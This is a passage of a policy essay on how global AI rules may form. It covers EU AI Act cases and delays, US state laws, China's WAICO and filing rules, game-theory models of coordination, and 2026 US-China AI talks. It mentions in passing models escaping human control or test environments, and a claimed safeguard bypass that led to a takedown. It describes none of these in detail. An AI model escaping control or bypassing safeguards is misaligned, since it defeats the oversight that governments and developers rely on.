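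The Commission may open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Some lawyers think the cases will fail because the law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers the escapes, the EU can regulate the model that a lab sells in Europe but has much less control over what the lab does while building it. If the Commission wins, the EU would gain some control over safety practices inside American labs, which is more than the US federal government has by statute.

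### What the EU has postponed

The rules for high-risk systems, which make up most of the act, don't apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus on AI, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of those rules were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the package also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The current timetable is below, with the later dates taken from AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's regulator.

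| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on tools that make fake nude images; marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring (previously August 2026) |
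| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the law's general requirements into detailed specifications by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. Another reason was competitiveness. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

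The US government was pushing in the same direction. It accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to looser digital rules. But the Commission had proposed the omnibus five days earlier, and the package left the obligations that matter most to the American labs, those on general-purpose models, largely on schedule. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

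### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT, when the AI Act was only a proposal. They expected companies and governments outside the EU to adopt parts of it, and they thought the EU would have more influence than Washington or Beijing. They were most confident about high-risk products from multinational companies, such as medical devices and perhaps software for managing workers, and less confident about credit scoring and government systems, where suppliers tend to be local. Nobody can check this part of the forecast before the end of 2027. Most of the evidence so far is about general-purpose models, which were a side issue in 2022.

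The forecast has held up fairly well on market size. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for at least 15% of the world AI market, and the leading American labs have stayed in the EU.

The evidence on regulatory capacity is mixed. The AI Office has about 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), while the labs it supervises employ thousands. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, including Anderljung, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). That is substantial expertise by most governments' standards. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's skill at writing rules to keep compliance costs down, but companies can hardly plan for requirements when the standards don't exist.

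The EU's rules are stricter than American federal law, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. On safety, though, the code differs little from what the labs were already doing. Their safety plans are older than the code, so labs that follow its safety chapter outside the EU may only be continuing their own practice. In July, OpenAI explained how its safety work lined up with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but that doesn't show what it would have done without the code. The copyright and transparency chapters, which xAI rejected, would be better evidence of European influence because they include more measures that companies would not otherwise take.

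### Products withheld from Europe

European consumers can't easily move away, but companies can keep products from them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Euronews (2026) adds that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days later than in the United States.

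These figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects, because its duties on models began only in August 2025, near the end of the period, and GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory problem. But they show that companies often have an easy alternative to changing a product, which is to release it later in Europe. If a company complies with a rule late and only in Europe, the rule doesn't spread to other markets.

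Two recent cases concern features that run on top of a model. In June 2026 Apple said it would withhold its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU indefinitely (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*). *Why the EU won’t get iOS 27’s biggest new feature* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. In September Google blocked Gemini Spark, which carries out tasks for users on the web, in the EU, Switzerland and the UK without giving a reason (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). The AI Act is unlikely to fully explain Google's decision, because it isn't law in Switzerland or the UK. The think tank CEPA has reported that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being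 prudent.

Whether Bradford's last condition holds depends on which part of the product a rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a lab would rather not do it twice, so a test or a change to the training data made to comply with EU rules will usually benefit users elsewhere too. Features, labels and filters, however, are easy to switch on or off by country. Companies are therefore more likely to apply the AI Act's rules on testing and training data worldwide than its rules on what users see.

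Bradford's conditions also assume that the company is free to sell in the large market, but the company's home government can stop the sale. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take two models, Mythos and Fable 5, offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. The government cited a claimed way to bypass the safeguards, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). EU law could not keep the models available to European customers.

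### American states as regulated markets

The California effect may be repeating with AI. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's.

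New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but a company can use much the same safety framework in both states. Illinois has followed with a frontier AI law. A company can't publish a document for Californians only, so the duty to publish is very hard to limit to one market. As with the carmakers, companies that already comply in one state have a reason to want the same text in the others, and OpenAI now campaigns for this.

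It is less clear that California's power comes from its market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in the state, whereas the carmakers Vogel studied were mostly based in Detroit, Germany and Japan. California can regulate the labs as their home government, so SB 53 fits the view that the technological leader sets the rules almost as well as the view that the largest regulated market does.

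Europe's influence on the state laws is also uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that EU rules might spread first to California and then to the federal government. California's SB 53 became law two months after the Commission published its code, and it makes similar demands for safety frameworks. But in 2024 California's legislature had already passed a bill requiring safety plans, though the governor vetoed it.

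The federal government can undo state laws more easily than the EU's. California needs federal permission to set its own car emissions rules, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked that permission for several of the state's newest rules, including a phase-out of new petrol cars. Congress could also override state AI laws, as the White House has proposed. It can't override the AI Act, so the US government has to bargain with the EU or threaten it with tariffs.

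## The view that rules will follow infrastructure and the support of most states

Most countries have neither a frontier lab nor a market big enough to make OpenAI change a model, and China focuses its AI diplomacy on them. Its government argues that all states should make the rules together, mainly through the UN, and that the rules should help poorer countries develop AI as well as limit its risks. Chinese companies also sell networks and data centres to many of these countries. People who expect rules to follow infrastructure think these sales matter at least as much as the diplomacy, because a government that runs its services on Chinese equipment may adopt Chinese specifications and later vote for them in international bodies.

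### China's case for rules made by every state

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. The initiative gives development and security equal weight, as China (2025) noted when it submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology. Every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, would have an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back, evidently a complaint about American chip controls.

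In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang followed this with a thirteen-point Action Plan and a proposal for WAICO. The plan, published in full by China's state news agency Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep people from using. A model with downloadable weights fits this definition well, but the chips that run it don't, and poorer countries are short of chips too.

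Xi made the case himself when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) encouraged open source, insisted that AI stay under human control and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fall behind. He wanted governments to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards and to agree on a global framework soon. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

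According to the speech, China will over five years provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, and give 30 countries the use of its weather warning system. It will also develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Shared evenly among about 130 developing countries, the training comes to seven or eight places per country a year, which would be noticeable in a small ministry but is hardly enough to change how a whole government works.

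The best Chinese models may not stay open. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to give up open source yet. But she notes that frontier models are becoming more dangerous to release, and that rising training costs tempt companies to sell access instead. China can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could stop releasing new ones, and a model falls behind within months.

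China's complaint that existing bodies neglect development has some support. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI laws, declarations and institutions on their stated priorities. None of the eight from Western and like-minded countries made closing the gap between rich and poor countries central to its agenda, while six of the other seven did. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and reflect stated aims, not the money or chips actually provided.

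### From equipment to votes

Countries that use Chinese infrastructure can come to support Chinese standards without being persuaded that China's vision of AI is right. Chinese banks lend to a government, and Huawei or another Chinese company builds its mobile network or data centre. The supplier and Chinese ministries then train the officials and engineers who will run the system. When the country later writes a tender or a licence condition, its staff use the specifications they know, since others could require replacing equipment that already works. The country also votes at the ITU or ISO, where it has an interest in supporting drafts that match what it has installed. If a draft passes, WTO rules give other countries a reason to base their own product regulations on it.

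Beijing openly links infrastructure to standards. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, calls the Belt and Road's roads, ports and cables "hard connectivity" and its rules and standards "soft connectivity", and reports progress on both. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China, Russia and India, have endorsed closer coordination of AI rules and technical standards, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

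China's technology exports and training programmes are well documented. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Arindrajit Basu (2026) describes sales of 5G networks and facial recognition systems in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Huawei is an important supplier of AI infrastructure in several developing countries, often because its offers are cheaper and easier to deploy than Western ones. China also runs workshops on technology and governance and has set up AI cooperation centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

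There is less evidence that countries then adopt the supplier's specifications, and the evidence from digital television is mixed. Cuba chose China's broadcasting standard, DTMB, and China donated equipment for the early trials. Pakistan's long-term investment plan with China also provides for using DTMB. But across much of Africa, the Chinese company StarTimes built its digital networks to a European standard, DVB-T2, which many governments there had already chosen. Chinese money made DTMB easier to choose, but governments could accept it without giving up a European standard they had already chosen.

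The last step of the argument, that supplying equipment wins votes, is mostly inference. Axel Dreher and colleagues found in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018) that African countries that vote with China at the UN tend to receive more Chinese aid. The aid may buy votes, or China may give more to governments that already agree with it. Those votes were also on political resolutions, which may matter little to an engineer reviewing a draft standard on data formats. On AI, Basu writes only that China will "likely" use WAICO to build a common position and take it to the UN.

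China can gather support at the UN without WAICO. It and Zambia chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity building, which includes eighty countries and UN entities by Basu's count. The group put forward the Chinese AI resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. But the resolution gave governments very little to do, so its adoption doesn't show how many of them would back a Chinese technical standard that cost them money.

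Open models complicate the mechanism further, because the more freely China gives them away, the less hold it has over the people who use them. A country that relies on Huawei for chips, repairs and cloud software has a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but a ministry that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own machines needs nothing more from China, and its engineers can alter or replace the model. Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If so, the dependence will probably come from the chips and cloud services around the models.

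### WAICO's founding agreement

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By November, the organization had 38 founding members.

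SESEC, an office that represents Europe's standards bodies in China, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It quotes a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, but two fifths looks closer for both. China alone has more than 40% of the members' combined population. The list does not include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India or any EU member state.

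Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a law professor at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes:

- to develop people-centred AI that is available to everyone
- to expand cooperation and create fair, non-discriminatory conditions for AI's development
- to narrow the gap in access to AI
- to deal with its risks collectively.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build skills, support open-source work and promote agreement with the UN's AI process. It will also "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The matching function would bring Chinese suppliers and foreign governments together under an international organisation's name.

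WAICO has two organs, a Council of all members that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session and can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies. It needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so China could in principle be outvoted. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and as few as 18 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of that size.

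Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. That scale has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept it from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and the money must not distort WAICO's purposes. Under these rules, a Chinese cloud company could help fund the organisation that matches governments with AI suppliers.

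The WAICO agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify it. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) adds that the standing committee of China's legislature made the decision. Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members could be little more than a bilateral arrangement, because two of them would form a quorum. Any member can leave with a year's notice.

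### WAICO's powers over standards

WAICO's listed functions do not expressly include issuing technical standards or making its members follow them. "Align and coordinate" suggests comparing the standards that members already use, or agreeing on which ones to recommend. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists "harmonizing technical standards" among the main functions, which isn't much more specific.

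WAICO could still produce texts that work like standards. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). The Council could set up a committee to write them, and members could then copy them into law or use them in government contracts. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarises a Chinese proposal to create further mechanisms for coordinating AI standards. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might even adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but the functions he lists don't clearly provide for that.

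A WAICO guideline might also have little force in trade law. In 2012, WTO appeal judges ruled in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels that the body behind one set of rules didn't count as international, because countries could join only by invitation and the invitation wasn't shown to be a formality. WAICO is open to all states, but its Council must approve each application. The EU is a WTO member but not a state, so it may not be able to join. A country defending a regulation based on a WAICO text would have to address both problems.

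WAICO is more likely to influence standards by organising votes in other bodies. Its 38 founding members make up about a fifth of the ITU's 194 member states, too few to pass anything alone but enough to matter in a close vote. Under ISO's voting rules, a group this size would find it easier to block a standard than to pass one. But its members would have to send experts, read the drafts and agree with one another. Brazil and Iran, for example, have no obvious common interests in how to test a language model. Guey and colleagues expect WAICO to be "a caucus with an address", where developing countries prepare a shared position before meeting everyone else.

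### China's domestic rules as a model for other countries

China has detailed AI rules in force. The US federal government mostly lacks such rules, and the EU has postponed some of its own. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion have also had to carry out a security assessment and file the model. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed that filing.

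The assessment follows an unusually specific technical standard. It lists 31 risks, from discrimination and copyright violations to inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. It must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. This standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to complete its filing has good reason to follow it. Other standards are mandatory, including one for labelling AI-made content.

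In 2025 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled *China is leading the world on AI governance*. A foreign regulator could copy China's filing form, test questions and pass marks, and substitute its own list of forbidden content, even if its country had no frontier lab. European companies, by contrast, are still waiting for the technical standards that will explain what much of the AI Act requires.

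Other countries would find China's system easier to copy on paper than to enforce. China can enforce it because Chinese companies need the Chinese market and the government blocks many foreign services. If Togo asked Google to file a model and answer 2,000 questions about it, Google might withhold the product, as it has done in much larger markets. The filing rules also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so Chinese companies don't have to follow them when they sell to Togo. A country that buys a Chinese model therefore doesn't adopt the Chinese rule, though the model's weights may retain some of the behavior the rule produced.

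China's rules also cover some parts of AI much better than others. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that China concentrates on the safety of applications and places relatively few requirements on the underlying models. A government worried about AI agents escaping human control would find little to copy yet. This may change, since Schaefer expects stricter testing before release.

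### State control, thin detail and membership benefits

American critics think China's rules are dangerous to copy because of their content. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, published in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Chinese regulators have treated safety above all as the security of the regime. One of their examples is a safety benchmark, from a think tank under the industry ministry, that tests models on "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims, history and major government policies. They also expect that if Chinese rules spread, exporting will become easier for Chinese companies, while American exporters will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

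Basu adds that a Chinese language model might censor content about the right to protest wherever people use it. This is a fair concern about default settings, because most users never change them, but it is weaker for open models, which users can retrain. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

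State control of information can also spread without Chinese help. Basu points out that India and Indonesia, both democracies, have used internet shutdowns, blocking or surveillance, and he attributes the worldwide growth of such controls mainly to domestic politics. A government that censors AI may find China's rules convenient, but it probably wanted to censor AI already. A new censorship law is therefore not necessarily a Chinese success.

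Another criticism is that China has offered grand principles but few details. That was fair in May 2026, when Basu, Wong and Fedasiuk were writing. Guey and colleagues gave the proposed WAICO one point out of five on a measure of whether a body had published a charter, set up a secretariat and a budget, decided how it would vote and settled its membership. The agreement has since supplied most of this on paper, but the Council still has to write its financial rules and rules of procedure, and in August SESEC reported that members had not settled the leadership. András Hárs, a Hungarian law lecturer, wrote in Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026) that none of the statements about WAICO he examined discussed human rights, apart from a vague commitment to safe AI.

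Hárs also thinks some members joined for reasons unrelated to AI. In his view Kenya and Ethiopia, which owe China a lot for infrastructure, "had little choice" but to repay the favour. He offers no evidence that Beijing asked them to, and debt is a poor predictor of who signed. Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country, but it isn't among the 37 members on SESEC's list.

Countries can legitimately join an organisation for its benefits, as they join the World Bank for loans, but this makes a signature weak evidence of support for Chinese rules. Basu found that developing countries used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's vision. In May he wrote that they had not backed the proposed institution either, but 29 governments signed the agreement two months later. Schaefer still wants to see a broader range of countries join before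 she believes that WAICO is gaining ground.

WAICO's membership so far looks much as Guey and colleagues predicted in June. They expected it to attract mostly developing countries, set no political test for entry and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, a Western-led group that is now part of the OECD. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear to belong to both. WAICO has therefore attracted many governments that the Western-led group left out, but hardly any of the countries that write most AI rules today.

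China tells its critics that a body open to every state is fairer than a club of rich ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the principle in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Hárs points out that Guterres did not explicitly endorse the organisation. Both accounts can be true, since he could call WAICO a natural development without advising states to join it. His objection to governance by a handful of countries would also apply to WAICO if China ended up running it.

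Some of the praise was stronger. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times wrote in *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), an editorial it sent abroad as a press release, that the whole world "looks to China for solutions".

The United States has made China's offer look better by competing less with it. Basu notes that at the start of 2026 the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build technical skills. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in international AI bodies and shape their rules, even if much of China's activity there is for show.

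Many of the governments that China is courting don't intend to choose a side. Serbia signed the WAICO agreement and has taken large Chinese investments, but as a candidate for EU membership it is also supposed to bring its laws into line with the EU's, including the AI Act.

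## The view that no single power can set global rules

Serbia's position is fairly common, and some people expect global AI rules to develop around countries like it. They think no single power can set the rules for everyone, but there are two versions of this view. In one, the world divides into blocs with different rules, and the countries in between pick what suits them from each. In the other, a rule can become global only if the United States and China both want it. Both versions could be right, since the blocs might disagree on most AI rules and still agree on some. Predicting which ones they will agree on is harder, and game theory helps with that.

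### When both sides want a shared standard

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how governments dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite imaging. He found that they were mostly arguing over which of several good deals to choose, rather than missing out on a deal that would have pleased everyone, and that their relative power explained much of the result. Governments set up international arrangements for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no country could get its way alone, but not for broadcasting or satellite imaging, where the stronger side could go ahead without an agreement.

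A small game with invented payoffs shows the problem. The United States and China both want a single standard, but each prefers its own. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China uses the American standard | China uses the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses the Chinese standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once one country has committed to a standard, the other does best to follow, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Nobody has to check that it keeps its word, since a device that secretly uses a different protocol fails to connect. The countries disagree only over who gets the payoff of 3. A country is more likely to get it if it moves first, has more customers or can lock the other out.

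The zeros are the least realistic part of the game, because China and the United States both have huge home markets and could each manage fairly well with a standard of its own. Suppose each gets 2.2 points when both keep their own standards. Neither would switch to the other's standard, since following brings only 2. The two standards are then worth 4.4 points in total, although a shared one would be worth 5. The countries could still agree on a shared standard if the winner compensated the loser. If both used the American standard and Washington gave Beijing something worth half a point, such as cheaper patent licences, each would have 2.5. But if going it alone were worth more than 2.5 to each country, no such deal could make both better off, and the bloc version of the view assumes that this is the case for much of AI.

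### When each side would rather cheat

Aggarwal and Dupont point out in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy* that states acting separately often get results they didn't want. A race to release untested models could be an example. Suppose the US and Chinese governments both want their labs to hold back dangerous models until someone has tested them. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. If neither holds back, each gets 1.

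Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing gets it 4 points instead of 3, and if the other races, 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing an agreement isn't enough to escape it, because each government would still gain by quietly breaking the agreement.

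Verification can change the calculation. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that the cheat gets 1 point instead of 4. On average, cheating is then worth:

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 points, so cheating is no longer the better choice once p, the chance of being caught, reaches one third. If winning the race were worth 10 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch cheating at least seven times in nine. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power therefore needs much better inspections than one that sees it as another useful technology. The people most worried about the race tend to expect the most from AI, so they also need the most reliable verification.

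Choosing formats for connecting AI agents to other programs or labelling AI-made content is mostly a coordination problem of the kind Krasner described. Limits on training, tests that delay a release and restraint in hacking are closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Incident reporting has elements of both, because two governments can easily agree on a form, but the one whose model caused an incident may not want to report it honestly.

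Some AI questions fit neither game. China wants models to refuse to help people overthrow the socialist system, but the United States gains nothing from a shared rule about that. American chip controls are meant to hold China back, so there may be no version that both governments prefer to the current one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. This order makes sense if the early agreements are ones governments want to keep anyway, because it postpones the hardest agreement, on who slows down, until governments have some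 way to verify compliance.

### Drezner's four outcomes

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner explained how bargains between powerful states affect everyone else. He claimed that agreement between the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He defines great powers as places with markets large enough to make their governments what he later called "rule-makers rather than rule-takers" (Drezner, *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*). In 2007 he counted two, the United States and the EU.

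The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) sets out the conditions for Drezner's four outcomes. The examples in the third column below come mainly from *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, his essay about the book. The AI cases are only rough matches.

| Outcome | Conditions | Drezner's example | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | The great powers agree and other countries don't strongly object | Technical management of the internet | ISO/IEC 42001 |
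| Club standards | The great powers agree but many other countries resist | Financial rules after the crises of the 1990s | The network of ten governments' AI testing bodies |
| Rival standards | The great powers disagree and each has a group of allies | Genetically modified crops | The EU's AI Act and China's filing rules |
| Sham standards | The great powers disagree and so do the other countries, without forming clear camps | Rules on internet content | The 2024 UN resolutions on AI |

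The dispute over genetically modified crops is evidence against the view that the technology leader sets the global rules. The United States dominated production and the EU kept tightening its rules, but neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them. Farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups couldn't easily leave the industry or the market, so they fought to keep the rules they had. Drezner expects agreement to be hardest where domestic groups have invested most in the existing rules. If he is right, agreement on AI may get harder as companies build products and hire staff to comply with their home country's law.

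Sham standards are principles that governments endorse because the wording is too vague to enforce. They are easy to mistake for success, since a long list of signatures may mean only that signing committed governments to nothing.

China complicates Drezner's theory by adding another great power. Bach (2007), in *Winter 2007 (21.4) Review*, a review of Drezner's book, notes that agreement becomes less likely as the number of great powers grows. With three powers instead of two, three pairs could disagree instead of one. Bach also warns that the evidence is thin, because the situation Drezner describes had existed for only 20 or 30 years and all his cases were still changing.

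If power is measured by markets, a global AI deal has to include the EU as well as the US and China. People who think the US and China are enough are measuring power by who builds the models. That measure is reasonable for tests of frontier models, since a US-China agreement would cover nearly all the labs that make them. It is less reasonable for labels or hiring software, where the EU can set conditions for its own market whatever the other two decide.

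Ann Florini, who directed a research centre on globalisation in Singapore, made a broader objection in a 2007 reply to Drezner. She argued that China and India would have to become decision-makers and that governments weren't the only regulators. Public pressure over AIDS had forced drug companies to cut prices and drop a legal fight with South Africa, even though the formal patent rules favoured them. The AI safety plans that spread from one American lab to its rivals are similar, because they also began without an agreement between states.

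### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first dialogue in September as part of their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China, which suggests that both governments were treating AI partly as an economic issue.

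Trump and Xi sent confusing public messages about AI on 24 September, the day of their summit in Washington. That morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same. Roytburg contrasts this with Xi's statement hours later that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Trump and Xi reached a modest agreement at the summit, setting up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

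The two governments describe even this agreement differently. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On the same day, China's state news agency announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)" and didn't mention the new term (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The difference is probably harmless for now, but it would matter more in a binding rule, which has to define what it covers.

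More importantly, neither government has explained what counts as an incident. The term might cover any model that escapes its test environment, or only one that damages the other country's power grid. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not disclosed who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

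The United States and China also want different things from their dialogue. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (People's Daily, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026), which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

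Ahead of the next exchange, Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific Rim economies. Bessent's main AI news afterwards was that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He did not mention testing methods in the interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

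The chip dispute continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that the two governments might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

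The year's record shows that the United States and China can reach agreements, but it is only weak evidence that those agreements will produce global rules. The two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which requires little sacrifice and almost no verification. They have not agreed to slow anything down, and they have not written a rule or technical standard that a third country could adopt.

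### The UN and the Paris Call

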